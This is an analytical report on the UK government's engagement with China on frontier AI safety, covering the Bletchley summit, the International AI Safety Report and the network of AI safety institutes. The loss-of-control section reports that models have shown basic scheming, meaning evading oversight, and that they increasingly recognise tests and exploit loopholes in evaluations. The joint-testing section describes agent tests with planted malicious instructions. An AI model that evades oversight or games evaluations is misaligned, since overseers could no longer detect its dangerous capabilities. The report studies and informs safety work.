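# The UK government's engagement with China on frontier AI safety

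## The invitation to China for the Bletchley summit, 2023

Since 2023 British governments of both main parties have argued that the world cannot manage the risks of the most capable AI systems without China, while treating China as a security challenge. The first occasion to act on that view was deciding whom to invite to an international summit on frontier AI, which Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative Prime Minister, announced in June 2023. Frontier AI is the government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) justified the summit by arguing that such models could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, help criminals with cyber-attacks and, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, escape human control. He also argued that so far only the companies building the models were testing them.

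Relations with China were bad but had recently shown some signs of improving. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), the government had barred the Chinese firm Huawei from Britain's 5G network because of its close ties to the Chinese state, and its 2023 foreign policy review called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". In September, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. HuffPost UK reported that some Conservative backbenchers wanted ministers to label China a "threat"; Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge". But in August James Cleverly had become the first Foreign Secretary to visit Beijing in five years, and in September Sunak met Premier Li Qiang in Delhi, as Global Times' *AI summit a litmus test for UK approach toward China* noted with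 approval.

### How the government decided

Ministers left open all summer whether they would invite China. On 10 August, *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, still listed Chinese participation as unsettled, along with the summit's date and who in government was running it. Several people outside government argued for inviting China. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The National that the summit's success depended largely on whether China came (O'Callaghan, 2023). Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Business and Trade Committee, wrote that China "ought to be" there, though he conceded that tension between Beijing and Washington would keep military AI off the agenda, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023). The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) described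 the alternative of a smaller gathering for the G7 and other liberal democracies, and thought the choice between the two was the biggest decision officials faced.

The government decided to invite China to only "parts of the summit", according to CADE's *UK defends decision to invite China to upcoming AI safety summit*. The idea of a partial invitation was public by 17 September, when the Chinese state newspaper China Daily attacked it in *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). Two days later Cleverly confirmed that China had been invited, as Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor, told POLITICO Tech, "We're not going to invite China to every single part of ..." (*U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China's invitation to AI summit*).

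Beijing was slow to commit to attending. Shortly before Sunak's speech of 26 October, Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told BBC radio that the Chinese had accepted, but that "we'll wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. In the speech, Sunak defended the invitation and admitted that he could not guarantee anyone would come. One reason for doubt was that the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 17 October. Two days before the summit, Chatham House judged that Beijing was keeping open the option of a last-minute withdrawal.

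### The government's reasons

Sunak argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. An invitation alone meets that standard, whether or not China attends, signs anything or keeps its word. The argument also assumes that China was a leading AI power, and in autumn 2023 the case for that rested more on its prospects than on its existing chatbots. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) cites Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, as saying that ChatGPT sometimes beat ErnieBot, the rival product from the Chinese company Baidu, even on prompts in Chinese. Ding thought heavy investment could soon change that, and he counted China and the US as the two major players.

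A better argument for inviting China in 2023 came from outside government. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* collects views from a discussion held by GovAI, a research organisation. Several participants pointed out that China was likely to be absent from the OECD and G7 talks where Western states would draft principles for AI. They also thought China's own AI policy might stay open to change only for a while, after which Beijing would be more inclined to reject rules written without it. If they were right, inviting China later would have been less useful.

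Cleverly argued that ministers could not protect the British public "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". The science department repeated this on 17 October in a written answer to an MP, *China: National Security* (2023), and added that frontier risks such as AI-assisted biological or cyber-attacks are "inherently international in nature". That is hard to dispute, since a model trained in China could help an attacker anywhere. Chinese conduct therefore matters to Britain, but neither Cleverly nor the department explained how a two-day summit would change it.

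The written answer also failed to answer the MP, who had asked what assessment the department had made of the invitation's effect on national security. It gave reasons for inviting China but no assessment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Paul Scully, the technology minister, said six days later that the government had "actively considered national security" in choosing guests, but he gave no detail. He was answering an MP's question about the Chinese genomics company BGI.

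The minister for AI, Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), came closest to an answer on security. In City AM's *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for 'safety of species'*, he said the summit would deal with safety and "absolutely not" with innovations in AI, which Britain would not want to share "with anybody but our allies". It is easy to separate safety from innovation in a joint declaration but much harder in testing, because anyone who checks whether a model can help design a pathogen learns what the model can do and how to get it to do it.

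Hunt's limited invitation looks like an attempt to respect that difficulty. He argued that nobody building structures to make AI a net benefit to humanity could ignore the world's second-biggest economy, and that British officials would be "very open" about Chinese practices they found unacceptable. The arrangement let Sunak seek China's agreement on the risks while keeping the practical work among allies. But excluding China from some sessions gave it grounds to call the event political, as China Daily had already done, and the subjects reserved for allies were likely to be the most substantive.

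### The case against

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as Prime Minister, wrote to him in the week before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation. She was "deeply disturbed" by it, according to City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*. She argued that China had a fundamentally different attitude to AI from the West, that Britain should be working with its allies, and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had objected in September, telling the Daily Mail that China was a threat and that until Britain woke up to it "engaging with them only makes us look weak".

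The fullest written case against inviting China came from an investment firm. Air Street Press' *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit* argued that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, and that they had yet to agree among themselves on many of the issues at stake. The second point implies that democracies should settle a common position before talking to China. That plan might fail, since participants in the GovAI discussion expected Beijing to refuse a finished Western text, although one of them opposed inviting China at all.

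The sceptics had a stronger argument from experience of other negotiations. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall and Gordon that American diplomats had tried to treat shared concerns such as climate, space debris and biological risks separately, but came to believe that China "chronically subordinates" these to its wider manoeuvring against the United States. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed despite very bad relations. His example shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow interest. But that treaty came with international inspections, so neither side had to rely on trust, and Bletchley offered nothing similar.

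Allies were uneasy too. The report of Hunt's interview attributed the limits on the invitation to "hesitation from the U.S. and other allies". Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies* also names Japan and the European Union, but it is weak evidence because it is a short digest of someone else's reporting. The American position was awkward because Washington was restricting China's access to the chips used to train frontier models, and Chatham House noted an expectation that London would align itself more closely with the US. The US still sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to the summit.

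### What happened on 1 and 2 November

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with Raimondo at the opening session on 1 November. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences also attended, as did people from the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent and from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. According to the summary of Wu's speech in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, he called for stronger management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say. He offered to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides". Much of this came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched on 18 October. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* confirms that the delegation was there to promote the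 initiative.

Wu was more pointed in two passages. He defended the open release of AI models, which let Chinese developers build on Western work but which some in the West had begun to think dangerous. He also said that all nations "have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Drexel took as a reference to American chip controls.

That day China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrow systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The signatories accept that deliberate misuse and loss of control are both substantial risks, single out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain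 had wanted this language. Two weeks earlier Bloomberg had seen a draft that used the words "catastrophic harm" and named the same two fields, according to its report carried by Fortune (2023), and all of this remained in the version China endorsed.

The commitments are much softer than the diagnosis. Signatories resolve to

- identify risks of shared concern and build a shared scientific understanding of them;
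- build "respective risk-based policies" at home, working together "as appropriate" and accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances;
- support an internationally inclusive network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration says developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. It does not require any government to test a model, report an incident or restrain a company, so it would be difficult to show that a signatory had breached it.

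China's role on the second day is less clear. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world". China was not on the published list, and Wu did not appear in the handshakes or the group photograph. The next day his ministry announced that he had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). A British spokesperson would not comment. Dowden had told Bloomberg TV on the first day that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also raised another possible explanation, that Wu was junior to the others in the room.

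Other accounts support the ministry. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an analysis on the University of Southampton's site, reports that Wu attended the closed-door leaders' meetings. A commentary in the South China Morning Post reports that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Wu most likely attended closed discussions but not the session that produced the testing agreement. The British record cannot confirm or rule this out, because *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) lists the chairs and topics of that day's roundtables but not the attendees.

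The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries as participants in the testing agreement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten companies also took part, none of them Chinese. The governments agreed to see that outside evaluators test frontier models before and after release, including for national security risks, and to work on this with governments that have "aligned interests". They planned to develop common testing methods, second staff to one another and share results where it was safe. According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), all countries present backed a scientific report on frontier AI, to be chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but only "a number of countries" agreed to testing.

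It is unclear whether China refused to back the testing plan or was never asked. Reuters wrote that China "did not back" it, and the ministry declined to explain why. Dowden's remark suggests instead that Britain had decided in advance not to ask. The distinction matters for judging the invitation because the testing plan was the practical part of the summit.

Britain's contribution to the testing plan was a new public body, the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Sunak announced it on 26 October and launched it at the summit. Its first task was to be ready to evaluate the models due out in 2024. AISI followed the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had given £100 million. The Taskforce's advisers included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament.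 These origins, and AISI's privileged access to American companies' models, made it unlikely to begin by exchanging findings with a Chinese ministry.

### What the partial invitation gained and withheld

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) told the closing press conference that some had said "we shouldn't even invite China" and others had said there could be no agreement. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the second group, but the first had made a different claim. Truss predicted that China would not keep to what it signed, which a signature cannot disprove. Later Chinese behaviour could hardly disprove it either, because the Declaration requires so little. Sunak sounded more measured when he talked to Elon Musk after the summit, calling China's endorsement "a good start".

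China's endorsement still had some value, because China had signed a statement that frontier AI might cause catastrophe through misuse or loss of control at a time when, as Drexel observed, people in China voiced such worries less often than people in the West. China also gained the right to nominate an expert to advise on Bengio's report. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* placed the overall outcome near the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier. Chinese advocates of AI safety could also use the endorsement. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, cited it in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* as evidence of China's engagement with future AI risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Chinese attendance at Bletchley among the steps that led to China's own AI safety body, but it traces the process back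 to a few Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, so the summit's contribution was probably modest.

The invitation had few visible drawbacks for Britain. Some of the Declaration's wording suited Beijing, such as its allowance for "national circumstances" and its attention to developing countries, but India, Brazil and Kenya also signed and had their own reasons to want that wording. There is no public sign that Chinese officials learned anything sensitive, and the separate sessions made that less likely.

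The same separation kept China out of the testing agreement, the work that could have changed how anyone handles a dangerous model. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the ministers' report to Parliament a week later, listed the agreement among the measures agreed by "an unprecedented range of attendees" and did not mention that China was outside it. If British evaluators found a dangerous capability in a new model, their government now had a plan for sharing the result with Washington, Tokyo or Seoul, but not with Beijing.

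## Chinese experts and the International AI Safety Report

China was not part of the testing agreement at Bletchley, but it took part in the other follow-up work, a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Now called the International AI Safety Report, it synthesises research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Experts from Chinese institutions worked on all three, but the Chinese government nominated only one of these experts.

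### How the report is made

Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned Bengio to produce the report. The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). A UK government press release describes them as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Combined with the account of the review process that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give in the second edition, they produce this sequence:

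1. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The UN, the EU and the OECD have a nominee each.
2. Bengio chooses the writers, of whom there were more than 30 in 2026, and a separate group of senior advisers.
3. The writers produce early drafts, and outside specialists comment on them.
4. A consolidated draft goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and the writers decide which comments to accept.
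5. The panel sees a near-final version. If members still disagree, Bengio settles the wording, and any member can have a differing view noted in a footnote or appendix.

No government can therefore veto a sentence in the report. The rules formally covered only the interim and first full reports, but the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024, updated July 2025) presents the rules alongside the second edition as well.

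Nominees have rarely used their right to dissent. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, put objections on record. He found the tone "excessively negative" and wanted more on human rights and AI's effects on society. The contents pages of the two later editions list no section for differing views. The Chinese nominee's silence doesn't show that he agreed, since he may have got the changes he wanted earlier or seen no point in objecting publicly.

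A different design would give governments more power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council for a planned UN panel be able to amend the language of the panel's report by a two-thirds majority, to "encourage political buy-in". Beijing cannot soften a finding it dislikes in Bengio's report, but it also has no particular reason to defend the findings as its own.

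Britain's role is administrative but important. AISI hosts the secretariat jointly with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal, and supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition. Under the rules, the secretariat advises Bengio on which writers to appoint, collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers.

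The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Bengio's final say over the wording supports this, as does his statement that Britain agreed to the scientists' complete independence. But a Chinese nominee's comments still pass through a British government body that also tests models for national security risks. Britain has promised to provide the secretariat only until participating countries agree on a long-term international home, and AISI was still hosting it in 2026.

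### Who takes part from China

China's nominee is Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The interim report and the first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), name him. The second edition names only the nominating countries, but its abstract, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), includes him among the edition's 92 authors. The July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* also identifies him as China's nominee.

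Zeng is an academic with official connections. According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, he is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on the board of a national committee on AI governance. He has signed joint statements with Western scientists at meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Britain, by contrast, nominated government scientific advisers, and the United States nominated Commerce Department officials. Zeng can explain Chinese research to the panel and report the panel's findings in China, but he is poorly placed to speak for a ministry.

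The other participants were there in a personal capacity, because Bengio appointed them.

| Role | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's nominee | Yi Zeng | Yi Zeng | Yi Zeng |
| Senior advisers from mainland China | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | Yao and Zhang | Yao and Zhang |
| Senior adviser from Hong Kong | Pascale Fung, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Fung, for work done before she joined Meta | None |
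| Writers | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI; Leila Khalatbari, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Ng and Khalatbari | Ng |
| Company reviewers | No companies took part | Zhipu | None from China |

Yao and Zhang were already worried about AI before they joined the project. Both had written a paper with Bengio, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which the interim report cites. Their participation shows that prominent Chinese scientists share some of Bengio's concerns, but it is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

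The core group has been stable, but fewer others now take part. The loss of Zhipu, a Chinese developer of frontier models, is probably the most significant change. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, but no Chinese developer. The contributor lists contain no explanation. Britain most needs to understand the practices of the people who build China's models, and they no longer have a formal part in the review.

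### Who backed the 2026 edition

The second edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China and the UK but not the United States. In July 2025 the British list still named Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as the American nominee. That November, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), still gave the number of countries on the panel as 30. By February it had fallen to 29. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Its reasons are not known, and the Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked.

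"Sign" and "back" are imprecise here. A country on the list has nominated an expert and kept its name on the list. The panel "provided technical feedback only", and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. American companies and academics remained involved, so the scientific loss was small.

Even so, the sceptics of 2023 would not have predicted that the United States would leave a project begun at Bletchley while China stayed. Staying required very little of China, however, so it is stronger evidence that China wants to be included than that it is willing to accept limits.

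### Loss of control in two editions

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes experts' disagreement about loss of control without attributing positions to particular people or countries. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario in which one or more AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with no clear way of regaining it. According to the report, some experts consider this implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the harm could be so severe.

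The chapter then breaks the disagreement into two questions. The first is whether future systems will have the capabilities to undermine human control, such as deception, hacking and making copies of themselves. Experts agreed that existing systems lacked the capabilities to do so, but an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model had found the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means pursuing goals by evading oversight. The writers thought systems were unlikely to gain sufficient capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not rule it out.

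The other question is whether systems would use such capabilities. They might if someone instructed them to or if training went wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, and it learned to go to the coin's usual location. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. A more capable system that could tell when people were watching might learn to behave well only then. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report called this "at least a theoretical possibility" and found that the available evidence did little to show how likely it was.

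The executive summary of the 2026 edition drops the word "hypothetical" from the definition and leaves out the three positions included in the 2025 summary. It repeats that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but adds that they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

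This is a shift from reporting opinions towards reporting observations. Models had now been observed recognising tests, which is one precondition of the 2025 worry, although a model that does so is not necessarily hiding anything. The change does not show that the experts now agree on the probability of losing control, much less that the Chinese members hold any particular view of it.

The 2025 chapter also gives governments a reason to care about each other's views. It argues that competition can lead countries to accept larger risks to stay ahead, which may leave too little time for safety work. Britain and China could both accept that analysis and still disagree about who should slow down.

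### Does shared science build common ground?

British ministers have praised the report in general terms in their forewords. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary in 2024, wrote that "no one country can tackle this challenge alone". Her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, writing jointly with a French minister, called the report a testament to global cooperation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in 2026, credited "strong collaboration across countries". None of the three mentions China, and neither does Bengio in his own forewords. Donelan's point implies that Chinese participation is valuable, but the ministers do not explain in their forewords what they hope to get from it.

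The best argument for the report is that it gives officials a common set of terms. A British official who wants to discuss loss of control or misalignment with a Chinese counterpart can start from a definition that China's nominee had the chance to correct. The UK government also published a Chinese translation of the 2025 executive summary. The report's treatment of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is a useful example because China's delegate had defended open release at Bletchley. The 2026 summary covers both sides' main concerns in one paragraph, which recognises the benefits of such models, particularly for people with fewer resources, and warns that developers cannot recall them and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

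The channel has also lasted, with Zeng staying on the panel through Britain's change of government in 2024 and the American departure. The project's limited ambition probably helped, because a nominee who gives technical feedback does not need fresh political approval each time relations worsen. The United Nations University (2025) similarly recommends that scientific bodies of this kind stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, while making their findings directly applicable to decisions.

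The main objection to the report is that it makes no policy recommendations, so a government can accept every finding and change nothing. In the British panel list, the only task for members outside the drafting process is to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, and they face no penalty for neglecting it.

Chinese state media have at least covered the findings. China Daily's article on the 2026 edition emphasised the report's discussion of China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. It also quoted Bengio's remark that the pace of progress "raises daunting challenges". The emphasis suggests that the report appeals to Beijing partly because it gives China's own policies international recognition. Newspaper coverage is much weaker evidence that the science has reached decision-makers than a citation in a Chinese regulation,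 technical standard or ministry paper would be.

Some evidence indicates that official thinking in China remains distinct. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology, while American debate focuses on whether it could threaten humanity. These views are not direct opposites, since someone who thinks AI is governable may still want strict precautions. But the difference suggests that three editions of the International AI Safety Report have not produced a shared sense of the danger. The agreement the report has built so far is among scientists, several of whom already held similar views.

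Britain's project is also no longer the only one of its kind, because the UN now has its own scientific panel on AI, with Bengio as a co-chair. Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) named two Chinese scientists, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, among the candidates. When the panel published its preliminary report in July, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. China can therefore also join the discussion without going through a British secretariat. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the British-hosted report to frontier risks, partly to complement the UN's broader work, so it now concentrates on the subject that Sunak had most wanted to raise with Beijing.

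## China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes

Chinese scientists helped write the International AI Safety Report, but China is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that develop tests for frontier models together. The network grew out of a summit that Britain co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024. It first met that November with ten members, and it had the same ten in 2026.

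### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network's founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), declares a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". It suggests that these partners share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents, create evaluations together and promote research security.

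The signatories of the Seoul text were the European Union and the same ten countries that had joined the Bletchley testing agreement, which the text refers to in its first paragraph. The grouping that left China out therefore dates from November 2023, when only Britain and the United States had announced institutes.

China sent representatives to Seoul but did not sign the statement, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from Stanford University's DigiChina. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments for developers.

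The US then took the lead. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Network at Seoul, and her department and the State Department hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members in their own right, while Kenya was added.

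The mission statement in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and helping more countries take part. Members may share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", so each decides what to share.

### What the members do together

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts three joint testing exercises published by the Network. The pilot, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. The third, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use software tools to complete a task. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

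*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Singapore's strand. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools so that their actions had no real effects. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless requests in which a file contained a hidden malicious instruction or the agent might leak a password by mistake. Two other models judged each agent's conduct, and human annotators checked their judgments.

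UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the agents passed only about 40% of tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. The judge models disagreed with the humans on 23% and 28% of cases and were usually too lenient. A low pass rate does not measure only danger, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, in some scenarios, could not operate the tools.

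In the cybersecurity strand, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models on two public sets of hacking problems, varying the settings to see how the results changed. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The evaluators also found that faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

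The participants published these findings, which are useful to anyone who runs such tests, including Chinese evaluators. The nine languages included Mandarin, although no institute from mainland China took part.

### Why China was not a member

It is not clear whether anyone invited China. The Seoul text, the mission statement and the British government's announcements about the Network in 2025 and 2026 do not mention China, so they do not explain its absence. DigiChina reported in February 2025 that observers were speculating in private and that the "back story remains unclear".

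American officials left more of a record. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the San Francisco meeting (2024) quotes Raimondo on the importance of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners". She also told the Associated Press that every country should be able to agree on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, and that her department was still working out which other scientists might come, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. Some Chinese experts did join parts of the meeting. As at Bletchley, China had access to some of the discussions but was not part of the group that did the testing.

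China is most likely absent because the founders drew the members from allies and partners. This explanation fits Raimondo's words, the phrase "key partners" in the Seoul text and the list of signatories carried over from Bletchley. It is an inference, because none of these documents contains a rule that would exclude China.

Another explanation is that China had no institute to send. DigiChina thinks this was at least part of the reason, and China had no official national body in November 2024. But the requirement was loose. Three of the Network's members (Australia, Kenya and South Korea) were not on the list in Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* of jurisdictions that had set up institutes by that month. The Commerce Department was willing to accept an "equivalent government-backed scientific office", and IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified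 several government-linked Chinese institutions doing similar work. DigiChina also heard a theory that reverses the causation, in which Chinese officials held back from announcing an institute because they feared the embarrassment of not being invited.

American leadership can only partly explain who was invited to San Francisco. Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and signed its statement, and the British institute was the best resourced in the network. The published texts contain no sign that the British government wanted China included.

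Another plausible motive is the sensitivity of testing methods. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that institutes may not want to share their techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities with rivals, who could use them to build more powerful systems. This explanation comes from outside analysts, not from the founding texts.

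### China's counterpart body

China presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a think tank under the industry ministry. Its experts include Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who also work on Bengio's report.

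CnAISDA is very different from AISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad. AISI started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests models itself. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Some of its member institutions do test models, including for whether they help people make dangerous chemicals, but the paper found that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

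The document that CnAISDA shared at its launch called on safety institutes around the world to exchange best practice, with the United Nations as the central forum. It also proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". This proposal was close to the Network's original subject, and closer than some of the Network's members were at the time. France, for example, did not discuss the possibility of losing control of advanced AI when it announced its own institute a few weeks earlier.

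China has had a counterpart to the Network's institutes, CnAISDA, since February 2025 but has still not become a member. This is some evidence against the argument that China was absent because it lacked an institute. A defender of the Network could reply that CnAISDA is not equivalent because it is a coalition without laboratories of its own. It is also hard to know which Chinese body to deal with. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in 2026, lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and services with a stake in the matter, besides CnAISDA, and concludes that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

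At the Paris summit, China signed the declaration while Britain and the United States did not, although Britain had been expected to sign safety texts and China to hesitate. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. By that explanation, Britain wanted a more demanding text, so China's signature does not show that it had become more committed than Britain.

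### New names, same members

Later that month the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. The new name ties it more closely to national security, a field in which Britain treats China as a challenge. This probably makes a partnership with a Chinese body harder to defend in Parliament. The change is less noticeable in Mandarin, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

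The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the change as part of a wider trend. A group devoted to measurement ought to be easier for China to join than one devoted to safety among allies, but the announcement listed the original ten members, which do not include China. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten in its account of a meeting in Seoul, where the Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators.

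Contact with Chinese institutions has taken place outside the Network. Singer and colleagues report that AISI had approached Chinese organisations by mid-2025, but do not say which ones or what resulted. Singapore went further and worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Singapore has remained a member, so membership does not prevent a government from working with China on testing.

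AISI can examine many Chinese models without China's agreement, because several of the world's leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese. The open models in the Network's 2025 exercise might have included a Chinese one, but the published results do not name them. AISI cannot get access to models before release this way, and that access matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released. It also cannot learn about near misses inside a Chinese company.

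### The debate over membership

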